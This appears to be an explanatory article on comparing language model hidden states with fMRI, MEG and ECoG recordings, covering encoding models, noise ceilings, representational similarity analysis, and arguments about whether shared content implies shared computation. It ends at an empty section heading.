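# Whether language models and brains share content or computation

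## How language models are compared with brains

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict words from the words around them. As it processes a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers for each word. Researchers can use these numbers to predict activity in the brains of people who read or hear the same sentence, and they have reported this match with several kinds of brain recording and dozens of models. They disagree about the reason for it. The model and the brain may carry the same information about the words, and they may also reach that information by similar steps. Or both may just follow simpler properties of the text, such as how quickly the words arrive.

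The literature calls the match "alignment". *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for how far the internal representations of two systems agree. Neural alignment is the case where one of the systems is a brain. In AI safety, aligning a model has an unrelated meaning, getting it to act as people intend, so a high neural alignment score is no evidence that a model is safe.

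### From words to hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. This list is called a static embedding because it doesn't depend on context, so "bank" gets the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe produce only static embeddings.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step computes how much weight to give each of the other tokens in view and mixes in their information in that proportion. A second step transforms each token's list separately. The layer adds the results to the incoming list and passes the sum to the next layer. After a few layers, the numbers for "bank" depend on whether "river" or "loan" came before it, and the static embedding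 has become a contextual one. A token's list at a given layer is its hidden state. In GPT-type models, attention uses only earlier tokens, and the last layer's hidden state is used to compute a probability for every possible next token. BERT and related models use the context on both sides to fill in missing words. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct word more probable. It doesn't directly constrain what the intermediate hidden states contain, and ordinary training uses no brain data.

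A language model can represent each token with thousands of numbers in each layer. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) gives the dimensions of OPT, a family of models that Meta released openly. The smallest version has 125 million parameters (adjustable weights) and 12 layers, with 768 numbers per token in each layer. The largest has 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, with 12,288 numbers per token in each layer.

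Comparing a model with a brain requires these numbers, but the companies with the strongest models sell access only to the output. The studies therefore use open models, mostly small ones, whose weights researchers can download and run. Antonello and colleagues noted in 2023 that the field had mostly used GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, or models of similar size. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) again focused on GPT2-XL, partly to re-test older results, and added newer models from the Llama-3.2 and RWKV-4 families. All of these are far smaller than the strongest models of 2026, so this literature's findings about "language models" are based on relatively small ones.

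### What the recordings pick up

Most of the brain data come from three recording methods. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises in a region after its neurons are active. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors outside the head to measure the weak magnetic fields that neural currents produce. For electrocorticography (ECoG), surgeons place electrodes on the surface of the brain, which they do only for medical reasons, usually epilepsy. The comparison below follows Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*.

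| Method | Signal | Detail in space | Detail in time | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen | Millimetres | Seconds | Slow and indirect |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Millimetres to centimetres | Milliseconds | Uncertain where a signal comes from |
| ECoG | Voltage on the brain's surface | Millimetres | Under a millisecond | Few patients, partial coverage |

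Each fMRI measurement blends the responses to many words. A scanner typically takes one picture of the brain every two seconds, in which time a speaker says about five words. The blood response also lags behind the neurons. Zhang and colleagues put its peak at 6 to 8 seconds after the activity, while *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians, puts it at 3 to 6 seconds. MEG and ECoG can follow single words, but MEG barely detects currents that point straight out of the head, and an ECoG study covers only the places where a surgeon had reason to put electrodes.

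### An encoding study, step by step

The standard tool is the encoding model, a regression that predicts brain responses from features of the stimulus. In a study by Antonello and colleagues, for example, three people each listened to about 95 podcast stories in a scanner, for about 20 hours in total per person. This produced about 33,000 measurements for each voxel, a small cube of brain that in this study was 2.6 millimetres on a side. The researchers ran transcripts of the stories through the language models and saved the hidden states at every layer.

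Words come at irregular intervals and scans come every two seconds, so the researchers interpolated the hidden states to the times of the scans. To account for the lag of the blood response, they then entered four copies of the features into the regression, delayed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) gives an example that also includes an undelayed copy, in which the regression predicts the response at 30 seconds from the features at 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 seconds. Each copy has its own weight, so researchers don't have to assume in advance how slowly a given voxel responds. MEG needs the same method with more closely spaced delays. In *Estimating Brain Activity with High Spatial and Temporal Resolution* (2025), the comparison model for MEG used 31 copies, delayed by 0 to 600 milliseconds in steps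 of 20.

Next comes the fit. Let y be the list of measurements from one voxel and X a table with one row per scan and one column for each hidden-state number at each delay. The regression looks for a list of weights b that makes Xb close to y. Ordinary least squares picks the b with the smallest squared error, ‖y − Xb‖². With hidden states this goes wrong, because there are so many columns and they correlate so strongly. The largest OPT model gives 12,288 × 4 = 49,152 columns against 33,000 scans. Infinitely many choices of b can then fit the data equally well, and most of them predict new data badly. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights:

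minimise over b: ‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too small, the regression fits noise, and if it is too large, the weights shrink until the features barely affect the predictions. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers usually choose λ. They try values spanning many orders of magnitude, fit the regression with each value on one part of the training data, and keep the value that best predicts another part. Then they refit on all the training data. A whole-brain scan has roughly 100,000 voxels, and researchers fit a separate regression for each one, then repeat the process for every layer of the model.

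The regression is linear because a linear map can only reweight and add up the features it is given, so it uses only information they hold in a directly usable form. A powerful enough nonlinear method, by contrast, could extract "dog" from a photograph's pixels, but it would be odd to conclude that a brain area responding to dogs represents pixels.

In the last step, researchers apply the fitted weights to data they kept out of the fit and correlate the predicted responses with the measured ones. For stories, it is safest to hold out entire stories or scanner runs, since neighbouring moments resemble each other. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026), with seven listeners, used a typical split, fitting on nine stories and testing on one other. The resulting correlation r is the raw brain score, and it is usually low. The ridge models in *Estimating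 Brain Activity with High Spatial and Temporal Resolution* reached about 0.07 for one participant's MEG sensors over the temporal lobe, and about 0.27 in the best-predicted quarter of another participant's fMRI signals.

For now, the small size of the models limits brain scores less than the amount of brain data does. Within the OPT family, Antonello and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in parameters improved the average brain score by about 4.4%, up to 30 billion parameters, after which the scores levelled off. Ten times as many training stories improved it by 122%. The researchers suspect that the plateau comes from the regression and not from the language models, which is consistent with the number of columns in the regression. With four delays, the 30-billion-parameter model has 28,672 columns, just under the number of scans, and the next larger model has 36,864, which is over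 it. These curves can't be used to predict what a frontier model of 2026 would score.

### The noise ceiling

Brain recordings differ even when the same person hears the same story twice, and no model of the story can predict the difference. A raw score of 0.3 may therefore be poor in a voxel with little noise but close to the best possible in a noisy one. The noise ceiling estimates the best score any model could reach given the noise, and dividing the raw score by it puts scores from different voxels and datasets on a common scale.

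When the same people have heard the same test story several times, the estimate comes from how well the repeats agree. Antonello and colleagues used

ceiling = 1 / √(1 + NP / (N × SP))

where N is the number of repeats the researchers average, SP the power of the signal that recurs from one repeat to the next, and NP the power of the noise. Take an invented voxel in which the noise is 30 times as strong as the signal. Ten repeats give a ceiling of 1/√4 = 0.5, so a raw score of 0.3 becomes 0.6. A single hearing gives a ceiling of only 0.18.

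Many language datasets have no repeats, so researchers estimate the ceiling from how well other people's brain responses predict a given person's, which is less reliable. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) derived what the common estimators converge to and checked the results on simulated and real recordings. When the repeats come from different people, whose brains express the same signals in different mixtures, the usual estimates tend to fall below the true ceiling. A ceiling that is too low inflates every model's score, which may explain why published scores quite often exceed 100% of the ceiling. The real recordings came from people looking at pictures or watching television, so the size of the error for language is unknown, though the mathematics does not depend on the stimulus.

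When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the score divided by that bound, capped at 1. If the invented voxel's ceiling of 0.5 were only a lower bound, the range would be 0.3 to 0.6. Some recent work partly follows this recommendation. For example, *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) reports both raw and divided scores.

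### Comparing similarities instead of predicting responses

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a model with a brain without fitting a mapping between them. Researchers take a set of sentences and compute how much the model's hidden states differ for every pair, then do the same for the brain's response patterns. A hundred sentences give 4,950 pairs, so the researchers get two tables of 4,950 differences, which they correlate. The correlation goes up if, in both tables, "the dog chased the cat" is close to "a puppy ran after a kitten" and both sentences are far from "the bank raised its rates". Because RSA compares only these differences, no number in the model has to correspond to a particular voxel.

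RSA and encoding models can disagree. Suppose that only 10 of the 768 numbers in a hidden state relate to what a brain region represents. An encoding model fitted with ridge regression can put most of its weight on those 10 and shrink the weights on the rest, so the brain score may be high. Plain RSA counts all 768 equally, so the other 758 dominate the distances and the similarity comes out low. A high brain score therefore means that the hidden states contain some brain-relevant information, perhaps in only a few of their numbers, while a high RSA score means that their overall arrangement resembles that of the brain responses.

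### Splitting the credit between features

Features of language are often correlated. Rare words tend to be longer, for example, and words late in a story have more context before them. Two sets of features that each predict brain activity may therefore predict the same part of it. Researchers test this with variance partitioning, which involves fitting one regression on feature set A, one on B and one on both.

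The calculation uses R², the share of the variance in the recordings that the predictions account for. Let A be a model's hidden states and B a set of static embeddings, and suppose that on held-out data R² is 0.10 for A alone, 0.07 for B alone and 0.12 for both together. Then:

- unique to A: 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05
- unique to B: 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02
- shared: 0.10 + 0.07 − 0.12 = 0.05

The static embeddings also predict half of the brain activity that the hidden states predict. Because both predict this half, it is not evidence that the brain follows one rather than the other.

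Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2022) discuss an example from vision, an fMRI study of people watching films. Labels for the objects and actions in the films predicted activity even in early visual areas, which respond to simple properties such as motion. But the labels were correlated with motion, and once the regression also included motion features, the labels added predictive value only in areas further along the visual pathway. Without the motion features, the result would have suggested that early visual areas represent meaning.

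The method has practical limits. Adding B can make predictions on new data worse, because the larger regression overfits, and the "unique" share of B can then be negative. Banded ridge regression, which gives each feature set its own penalty λ, reduces this problem. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) used it to enter two layers of a model into one regression. The number of shares also grows quickly with the number of feature sets. Three sets give 7 shares, and the 22 sets that Dupré la Tour and colleagues analysed by another method would give more than four million. Papers also report the shares on different scales. The fMRI study *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* gives their square roots, which would turn the 0.05 above into 0.22.

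### The 2021 study that set off the debate

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings, far more models than any earlier study of language had tested. It is now partly of historical interest, because Hadidi and colleagues showed that its main results depended on how it divided the data between fitting and testing, but much of the later argument is still a response to it.

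In the first dataset, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time, for a total of 627 sentences over two experiments. In the second, five patients with ECoG electrodes read 52 eight-word sentences, word by word. In the third, five people listened to stories of about five minutes during fMRI. The researchers looked only at the language network, the regions of the frontal and temporal lobes that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. They fitted linear regressions without the ridge penalty on 80% of the stimuli and tested them on the rest, repeating this five times with a different 20% held out each time. They kept each model's best layer. To estimate the ceiling, they predicted each person's responses from those of the others and extrapolated to an infinite number of people.

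GPT2-XL scored best overall, reaching close to 100% of the ceiling on the first two datasets and 32% on the stories. The ceilings were 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20, so the raw correlations were roughly 0.32, 0.17 and 0.06. The ceilings were between-person ones, which tend to be too low according to the analysis by Maier and colleagues.

The finding that drew most attention was that, among the 43 models, those better at predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles also had higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44). Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, showed no such relation. Models with higher brain scores were also better at predicting how long people take to read each word (a correlation of 0.65). Schrimpf and colleagues inferred that the brain's language system is "optimized for predictive processing",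 which is a claim about what the brain computes and is much stronger than the claim that its activity correlates with a model's. They used models that other people had built, which differed in size, design and training data all at once, and they noted that retraining many models from scratch to separate these factors would cost too much.

Even with random weights, before it had learned anything about language, GPT2-XL averaged about 51% of the ceiling across the three datasets. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as a sign that the transformer design is itself brain-like. They also checked that the scores of untrained models held up under RSA, which has no fitted regression that could inflate them.

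## What shared content and shared computation mean

Schrimpf and colleagues used correlations between scores to draw a conclusion about what the brain's language system is optimized to do. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what it means for a model and a brain to represent or compute the same thing, and researchers use "represent" and "compute" loosely.

### Three senses of content

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representations, and sorts these uses by what each requires. In the least demanding sense, a state has content if someone could decode information about something else from it, however complicated the decoder. This requires only a statistical dependence between the two. For example, a language model's hidden state carries information about earlier words in the sentence,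 and a person's heart rate carries information about how anxious they are.

Almost anything qualifies as content in this sense, and processing can't add any, because a function of a signal can't hold more information about the signal's source than the signal does. The retina's output therefore carries at least as much information about the object in view as any brain area whose only input is that output. Similarly, a plain transcript carries at least as much information about a story's topic as any layer of a language model that processes it, so content in this sense can be found without a language model.

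A stricter sense also requires the information to be in a format from which a simple readout, usually a weighted sum, can extract it. Recovering an object's identity from the retina's signals takes a complicated nonlinear decoder, but in the inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity can recover some information about the kind of object. The stages in between add no information, but they put it in a form that other neurons can use more easily. *Vision* (Marr, 1982) makes a similar point about numerals. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal and 100101 in binary. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse.

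Encoding models use this stricter sense because their regressions are linear. But the choice of a linear readout is partly a convention. Baker and colleagues point out that single neurons can perform some nonlinear operations, which makes the linear test too strict. The test can also be too lenient, because real neurons connect to only some of their neighbours.

The most demanding sense requires that the system itself use the information. A state can contain information in a convenient format without that information affecting anything that happens later. Researchers usually test for use by altering the state and observing the effect. Altering activity in the visual area MT changes a monkey's judgement of which way a field of dots is moving, which is good evidence that the monkey uses the motion information there. With a language model, researchers can change a hidden state and check whether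 the output changes as expected.

Behavioural evidence can sometimes replace the intervention. Baker and colleagues discuss studies in which frogs reportedly hunted cardboard cutouts that had only the rough shape and movement of worms. If so, the frogs' prey detection uses only features that the cutouts and worms share. This inference depends on the frogs' behaviour. If the researchers had only recorded neurons responding alike to worms and cardboard, they would have learned what information was present but not whether the frogs used it.

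In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) draw on the philosopher Rosa Cao. They count a pattern of activity as representing something if researchers can both reliably decode that thing from the pattern and change the system's behaviour in the expected way by altering the pattern. In a 2022 talk, *What are representations for?*, Cao likewise distinguished the physical vehicle, the information in it and its function.

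Philosophers add a condition about use because correlation alone doesn't determine what a state is about. Robins and De Brigard give a standard example in *Introduction to the Topical Collection ‘Locating Representations in the Brain’*. Animals with hearts also have kidneys, so whatever correlates with having a heart correlates with having kidneys, yet a thought about hearts isn't a thought about kidneys. Language has many pairs of properties that correlate more loosely, such as a word's rarity and its length.

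Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, offers a way to choose between such candidates. He imagines a small machine that moves along a workbench until it reaches a power source. An internal quantity increases with the machine's position on the bench. If light falls on the bench from one side, the quantity also correlates with brightness. For Shea, a state represents the property whose correlation with it directly explains how the system does its task. The correlation with brightness explains the machine's success only given that brightness correlates with position, so the quantity represents position. As a rough test, he suggests imagining each correlation getting stronger or weaker while the other stays fixed. The property whose correlation most affects the machine's success is the best candidate for content.

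Shea regards the result as an objective fact about the system. The philosopher Frances Egan objected that his account has an unrecognised pragmatic element, and Shea (2019) replied to her. The test is also hard to apply to language in practice, because it requires a task at which the system can succeed or fail. Training gives a language model such a task, but it is much less clear what task a person is doing while listening to a podcast in a scanner, and this is part of what researchers disagree about.

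### Marr's levels and four grades of shared computation

Marr argued that understanding an information-processing device takes explanations at three levels, and used a supermarket cash register as his example. The top level covers what the device does and why. A register adds because addition fits what shoppers and shops expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether the shopper pays for them in two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions define addition. The middle level covers how the register adds, including its representation of numbers (say, decimal digits) and its algorithm (add the last digits first and carry). The bottom level is the hardware. A child adding on paper may use the same algorithm as the register on different hardware.

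Marr's terms can mislead here because he calls the top level the "computational theory". People who ask whether models and brains share computation sometimes mean that level, but more often they mean the middle level, the algorithm. Nobody in this debate claims that models and brains share hardware. The claims people do make differ considerably in strength.

Two systems compute *the same input-output function* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. The evidence for this is behavioural, so it doesn't require a brain scan. For language, it isn't obvious which outputs to compare, because a model produces probabilities and a listener usually gives little observable response. Researchers use substitutes such as reading times, as Schrimpf and colleagues did. A convincing case would need agreement over a wide range of sentences, including ones that people misread.

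Two systems share an objective if both developed by getting better at the same task, which for language models and brains is usually taken to be predicting the next word. This claim is hard to rank against other claims of sharing, because two systems can have the same objective and end up with different abilities. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that brain scores can't establish a shared objective. They accept that if the brain encodes some feature, a model that also encodes it should fit the brain better, other things being equal. The argument for a shared objective reverses this inference, concluding that the brain must be predicting words because the models that fit it best are good at predicting words.

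Antonello and Huth showed the flaw in this reasoning by applying it to translation. They measured how well different language representations predicted the internal features of an English-to-German translation model, and these results correlated with the representations' brain scores at 0.78. By the same logic, the brain's objective when listening to English would be to translate it into German, but none of the five listeners spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth would accept a neural circuit that encodes prediction as a learning objective as strong evidence. They are more sceptical of evidence that brain activity anticipates a coming word, because information the brain produces for another purpose may also be useful for prediction.

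Sharing the *order of intermediate results* means that both systems work out the same things in the same sequence, for example a word's grammatical category before its role in the sentence. Testing this requires recordings of brain activity over time. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) used such recordings from people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. For each model layer, the study found when the brain score peaked after a word's onset, then checked whether deeper layers peaked later.

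Shea describes a more specific method from research on decisions, called model-based fMRI. People choose repeatedly between images whose chances of giving a reward change over time. The researchers write down several algorithms that could produce those choices, each with its own intermediate quantities, such as the expected reward or the error in the last expectation. They then look for brain areas whose activity follows these quantities from trial to trial, check that the quantities appear in a plausible order, and see which algorithm fits best. Shea cautions that not all of the method's assumptions have strong support yet. Still, the method starts with candidate algorithms that differ in their intermediate quantities, whereas a study of a language model's layers usually starts with thousands of numbers per word whose meanings nobody specified in advance.

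A language model and a brain use *the same operations* if they compute the same intermediate results and derive each one from the earlier ones in the same way. The brain would then do something equivalent to a transformer's attention step. The best evidence would be that changing the same intermediate result in both systems has the same consequences. Researchers can make such changes freely in a model but hardly at all in a healthy person.

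We have some reason to doubt the claim in advance. Towards the end of *Vision*, Marr writes that his levels aren't really independent, because the choice of algorithm depends partly on the hardware. Earlier in the book, he notes that a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates. An algorithm that works well on one may therefore work badly on the other.

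### Two ways to add three prices

Marr also observed that several algorithms can often do the same job even when the representation is fixed. Suppose two cash registers each add three prices, a, b and c. One keeps a running total, so it adds a and b and then c. The other adds b and c first and then a. For prices of 4, 7 and 9, they go through these states:

| Register | Subtotal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
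| Running total | 4 + 7 = 11 | 11 + 9 = 20 |
| Last pair first | 7 + 9 = 16 | 4 + 16 = 20 |

The registers' totals agree for every possible basket, so someone who records only their final states will find a perfect correlation between them. Recording more baskets won't reveal that the registers work differently.

Recording the subtotals helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose the three prices vary independently and by the same amount. Across many baskets, the subtotals a + b and b + c correlate at 0.5 because both include b. An encoding study would give the regression everything the first register holds at that moment, including both the subtotal a + b and the price c, which it has not yet added. The regression can then use c directly and estimate b from a + b, so its predictions of b + c correlate with the true values at about 0.87. A device that only stored the three prices would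 score 1, since b + c is a weighted sum of what it stores, so ranking the candidates by score would put it first even though it does no arithmetic.

Other comparisons do separate the registers. If the prices arrive one at a time, only the running-total register can have its subtotal before the third price comes in. A researcher can also change the subtotal, as long as the change leads the two procedures to different results. Setting it to zero makes the running-total register print 9 and the other print 4, but adding 1 makes both print 21. Finally, the researcher can choose baskets that give different subtotals, such as those with an expensive first item and a cheap last one. If a and c are always equal, the subtotals are too, and recording them won't distinguish the registers.

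Similar procedures can also produce states that look nothing alike. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Decrypting the program's state at any step gives the state that the ordinary calculation would have reached, so the two calculations match step by step. Yet a linear regression from one to the other could fail completely, so a low brain score wouldn't rule out shared computation. Lampinen and colleagues note that the technique is too slow for many practical uses, which may be a sign that practical limits push real systems towards simpler formats. But mismatches between representation and function also occur in ordinary trained networks, without deliberate scrambling.

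### The usual argument and where it can fail

Written out in full, the inference from brain scores to shared computation has one observation and two conclusions:

1. A model's hidden states predict brain responses held out from the fit.
2. So model and brain carry the same information about the words.
3. So they reach that information by the same steps.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* describes this as a common reading of brain scores and argues against it. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025), a recent example of this reading, compared human brain activity with more than 600 language and vision models. Among the language models, performance and brain alignment correlated at 0.89, and during training alignment improved before performance did. The paper presents this as evidence of a kind of convergent evolution,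 in which artificial and biological systems arrive at "similar computational solutions". But both results could occur even if models and brains compute in different steps. Better models might simply hold more of the information that brains also hold.

The observation itself can be unsound if the held-out responses come from moments right next to the ones in the fit.

Even a sound brain score may not show shared content, because the model and the brain may both just track simpler properties of the text. A score can show at most that they share some of the same information, so saying that they carry "the same information" is usually an overstatement. A raw correlation of 0.3, for example, accounts for 9% of the variance in the recording. Some of the rest is noise, but some may be information that the model lacks. The regression can also leave most of a hidden state unused.

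A genuine brain score shows shared content only in the sense that the information is linearly readable in the model and carried by the recorded brain signal. An fMRI signal isn't the neural activity that other neurons receive, so whether the brain uses the information remains open. Engineers can test use directly in two artificial networks by "stitching" them, which means feeding the activity of one into the later layers of the other and checking whether the combined network still performs well. There is no equivalent test for a language model and a listener's brain.

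*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment* argues that models and brains share content, but only a fairly modest amount. It proposes that brain scores may mostly reflect stable correspondences between word meanings, which persist across the layers of hidden states. If so, the model and the brain could represent word meanings similarly while combining them into sentences in quite different ways.

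Shared content doesn't imply shared computation because, as the cash registers illustrate, many procedures can produce the same result. The inference needs an extra premise, that so few procedures can do the job that any two systems that do it well must resemble each other. Lampinen and colleagues take seriously the possibility that limits on what a system can efficiently compute and learn push different systems towards the same solutions. They also suggest that the convergence may arise because the easiest features dominate every system's representations, whether or not those features matter most to what it computes. A brain score is consistent with both explanations, which is one reason why *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* leaves claims about computation to future causal experiments.

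### How sharp the distinction is

The running-total register's subtotal of 11 is both a step in a procedure and a piece of content. If two registers held the same quantity at every stage, it would be hard to argue that they computed the total differently. A complete match of intermediate contents therefore nearly amounts to a match of computation.

Conversely, deciding what an intermediate state represents can require a view about the computation. Shea discusses ALCOVE, a small neural network that sorts objects into two categories. Its input nodes respond to features such as size and brightness, its middle nodes to particular objects, and its output nodes to the categories. A middle node's activity correlates with both a particular object and that object's category. Shea's test of strengthening each correlation doesn't show which one the node represents, because confusing two objects from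 the same category causes no sorting errors. He therefore asks which set of contents better explains how the network does its task. The sequence "features, object, category" includes a step that "features, category, category" leaves out, so he concludes that the middle nodes represent objects.

Even when the intermediate contents match, a system may not use them to compute its answer. A register could show a + b on its display while a separate circuit worked out the total by the other route. The display would match the running-total procedure but play no part in computing the total. For Shea, a system implements an algorithm only if its parts carry the right information and the system processes them in the way the algorithm requires.

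The other gap is the level of detail. A register might get from 4 + 7 to 11 by looking up the answer in a table or by counting up from 4, so two registers with identical subtotals could still differ in their smaller intermediate results. Whether two systems "compute the same way" therefore depends on how finely someone divides the process. A model and a brain could share the large steps of understanding a sentence without sharing any of the small ones.

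This is far from being a practical problem with current brain data. Each fMRI scan blends the responses to several words, and many studies report only the score of the model's best layer. That is much closer to comparing the registers' totals than to following their subtotals.

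## Why similar representations do not settle the computation

The cash registers are an invented case, and trained networks might not behave like them. Researchers can check this on artificial networks whose task they set. They know what each network computes and can read all of its internal numbers, so they can test whether the usual comparisons give the right answer.

### Two questions, one visible answer

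In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks to answer two yes-or-no questions about a row of 32 ones and zeros. The easy question was whether one particular digit was a one. The hard question was whether four other particular digits included an odd number of ones. None of the four gives any hint of the hard answer on its own, because the answer always depends on the other three. After enough training, the networks answered both questions perfectly on rows they had never seen.

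The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the activity of the last layer before the answers each answer accounted for. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues describe in *Representation biases*, the easy answer accounted for over 50% and the hard one for around 5%. Yet the network computes both answers as weighted sums of this layer's activity and gets both right.

A researcher who looked only at the layer's strongest signals would miss the network's answer to the hard question. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions in which the layer's activity varied most, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better than chance on the hard question.

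RSA goes wrong for the same reason. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard question didn't look much like each other. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard questions resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy questions about the same inputs. Using RSA to identify networks that do the same job would have matched the wrong ones.

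Part of the cause is that networks learn easy features almost at once, and what they learn first tends to take up more of the activity. When the researchers trained the hard question first, the gap narrowed, but the easy answer still dominated.

The rest comes from the number of ways to code a hard feature. The simplest example is XOR, which asks whether exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is on. One network could detect "at least one on" and "both on", and subtract the second from the first. Another could detect "only X on" and "only Y on", and add them. Their hidden units would take these values:

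| X, Y | Network 1: at least one on | Network 1: both on | Network 2: only X on | Network 2: only Y on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Network 1 has the same hidden state for 0, 1 and 1, 0, so that state doesn't show which input was on. Network 2 has the same hidden state for 0, 0 and 1, 1, so that state doesn't show whether both inputs were on or both were off. Therefore no formula, linear or otherwise, can fully recover one network's hidden states from the other's. If the four inputs are equally common, a linear regression accounts for only a third of the variance in each unit. The match is even worse under RSA, where the two networks' tables of squared distances correlate at −1, although the networks give identical answers.

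An easy feature has no such variety, because all the natural ways of coding it are equivalent up to a linear transformation. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard question first and counted every pattern of its four inputs as well as the answer. Researchers can make that correction only if they already know which inputs matter, and nobody knows that for a brain.

The biases don't all go in the same direction, so no simple rule corrects for them. Features that were rarer in the training data accounted for less of the activity. One kind of image network favoured shape over colour, although it learned colour first. The experiment closest to language used transformers that answered questions about English sentences built from an artificial grammar. Sentence structure accounted for the most variance in the part of the network that reads the sentence, but the identity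 of particular nouns accounted for the most near the output. These networks learned to classify sentences rather than predict words, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to language models.

If easy features dominate brain recordings too, a model could match the recordings well while lacking whatever the brain uses for the hard parts of understanding a sentence. Lampinen and colleagues present this as speculation, since brains learn by different rules than models do and have to save energy, which may give them different biases.

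### What the output leaves open

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom a network has when its output is fixed. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. An input x produces a hidden state h = W₁x and an output W₂h = W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

so a network with the weights on the left gives the same output for every input, while its hidden state changes from h to Qh. If the columns of H are the hidden states for a set of inputs, RSA can start from the table of similarities HᵀH. The new network's table is HᵀQᵀQH. It is guaranteed to match the old one only if QᵀQ is the identity, which means that Q just rotates or reflects the hidden states. Stretching them changes the table.

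To show how much freedom this leaves, Braun and colleagues found an optimal solution to a task about items in a hierarchy. The solution's hidden states, plotted as points, form a picture of an elephant. In a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, they also reshaped the activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the label the network gave any training image.

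A linear regression can undo Q, so stretching alone wouldn't lower a brain score. But a hidden layer can also carry information that the output ignores, and that does affect regressions. Suppose that three networks each receive two unrelated numbers, x₁ and x₂:

| Network | Hidden state | Readout weights | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (x₁, 0) | (1, 0) | x₁ |
| B | (x₁, x₂) | (1, 0) | x₁ |
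| C | (x₁, x₂) | (0, 1) | x₂ |

B and C have identical hidden states but compute different things. A and B compute the same thing, but A's hidden state carries no information about B's second unit. As a result, B's hidden state predicts all of A's, but A's predicts only half of B's. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams warns against treating prediction scores as measures of similarity because they depend on which system is used to predict the other. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, prediction scores depended mainly on how much irrelevant information the hidden layers carried, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

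They then asked what would remove the freedom. Noise in the inputs doesn't. If its variance is σ², it adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected error, which depends only on the product of the two weight matrices and not on how the network divides the computation between them. Good performance on new data also constrains only the product. Noise in the weights does remove the freedom, because the expected error it adds grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X contains the inputs. This sum depends on each layer separately, and every solution that minimises it has the same similarity table.

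This may be one reason why real systems often look alike. Synapse strengths fluctuate, and some common training methods favour small weights, so brains and models could face similar pressure. Braun and colleagues caution that this would be a bias of particular systems, not a general principle. The proofs cover only linear networks, though simulations with small nonlinear ones agree with them.

In all these networks, a weighted sum of the last hidden layer still gives the answer. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers, removes even this way of reading the answer. One simple cipher cubes each number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The numbers 1 to 8 become 1, 8, 27, 31, 26, 18, 13 and 17, which don't rise and fall with the originals. Multiplying 2 by 4 in encrypted form means multiplying 8 by 31, which gives 248. The remainder is 17, the encrypted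 form of 8. This cipher can only multiply, whereas full schemes can carry out any calculation built from additions and multiplications. A system therefore needn't hold the quantities it computes with in an easily readable form, though nobody thinks that brains encrypt their activity.

### Does the best-fitting model win?

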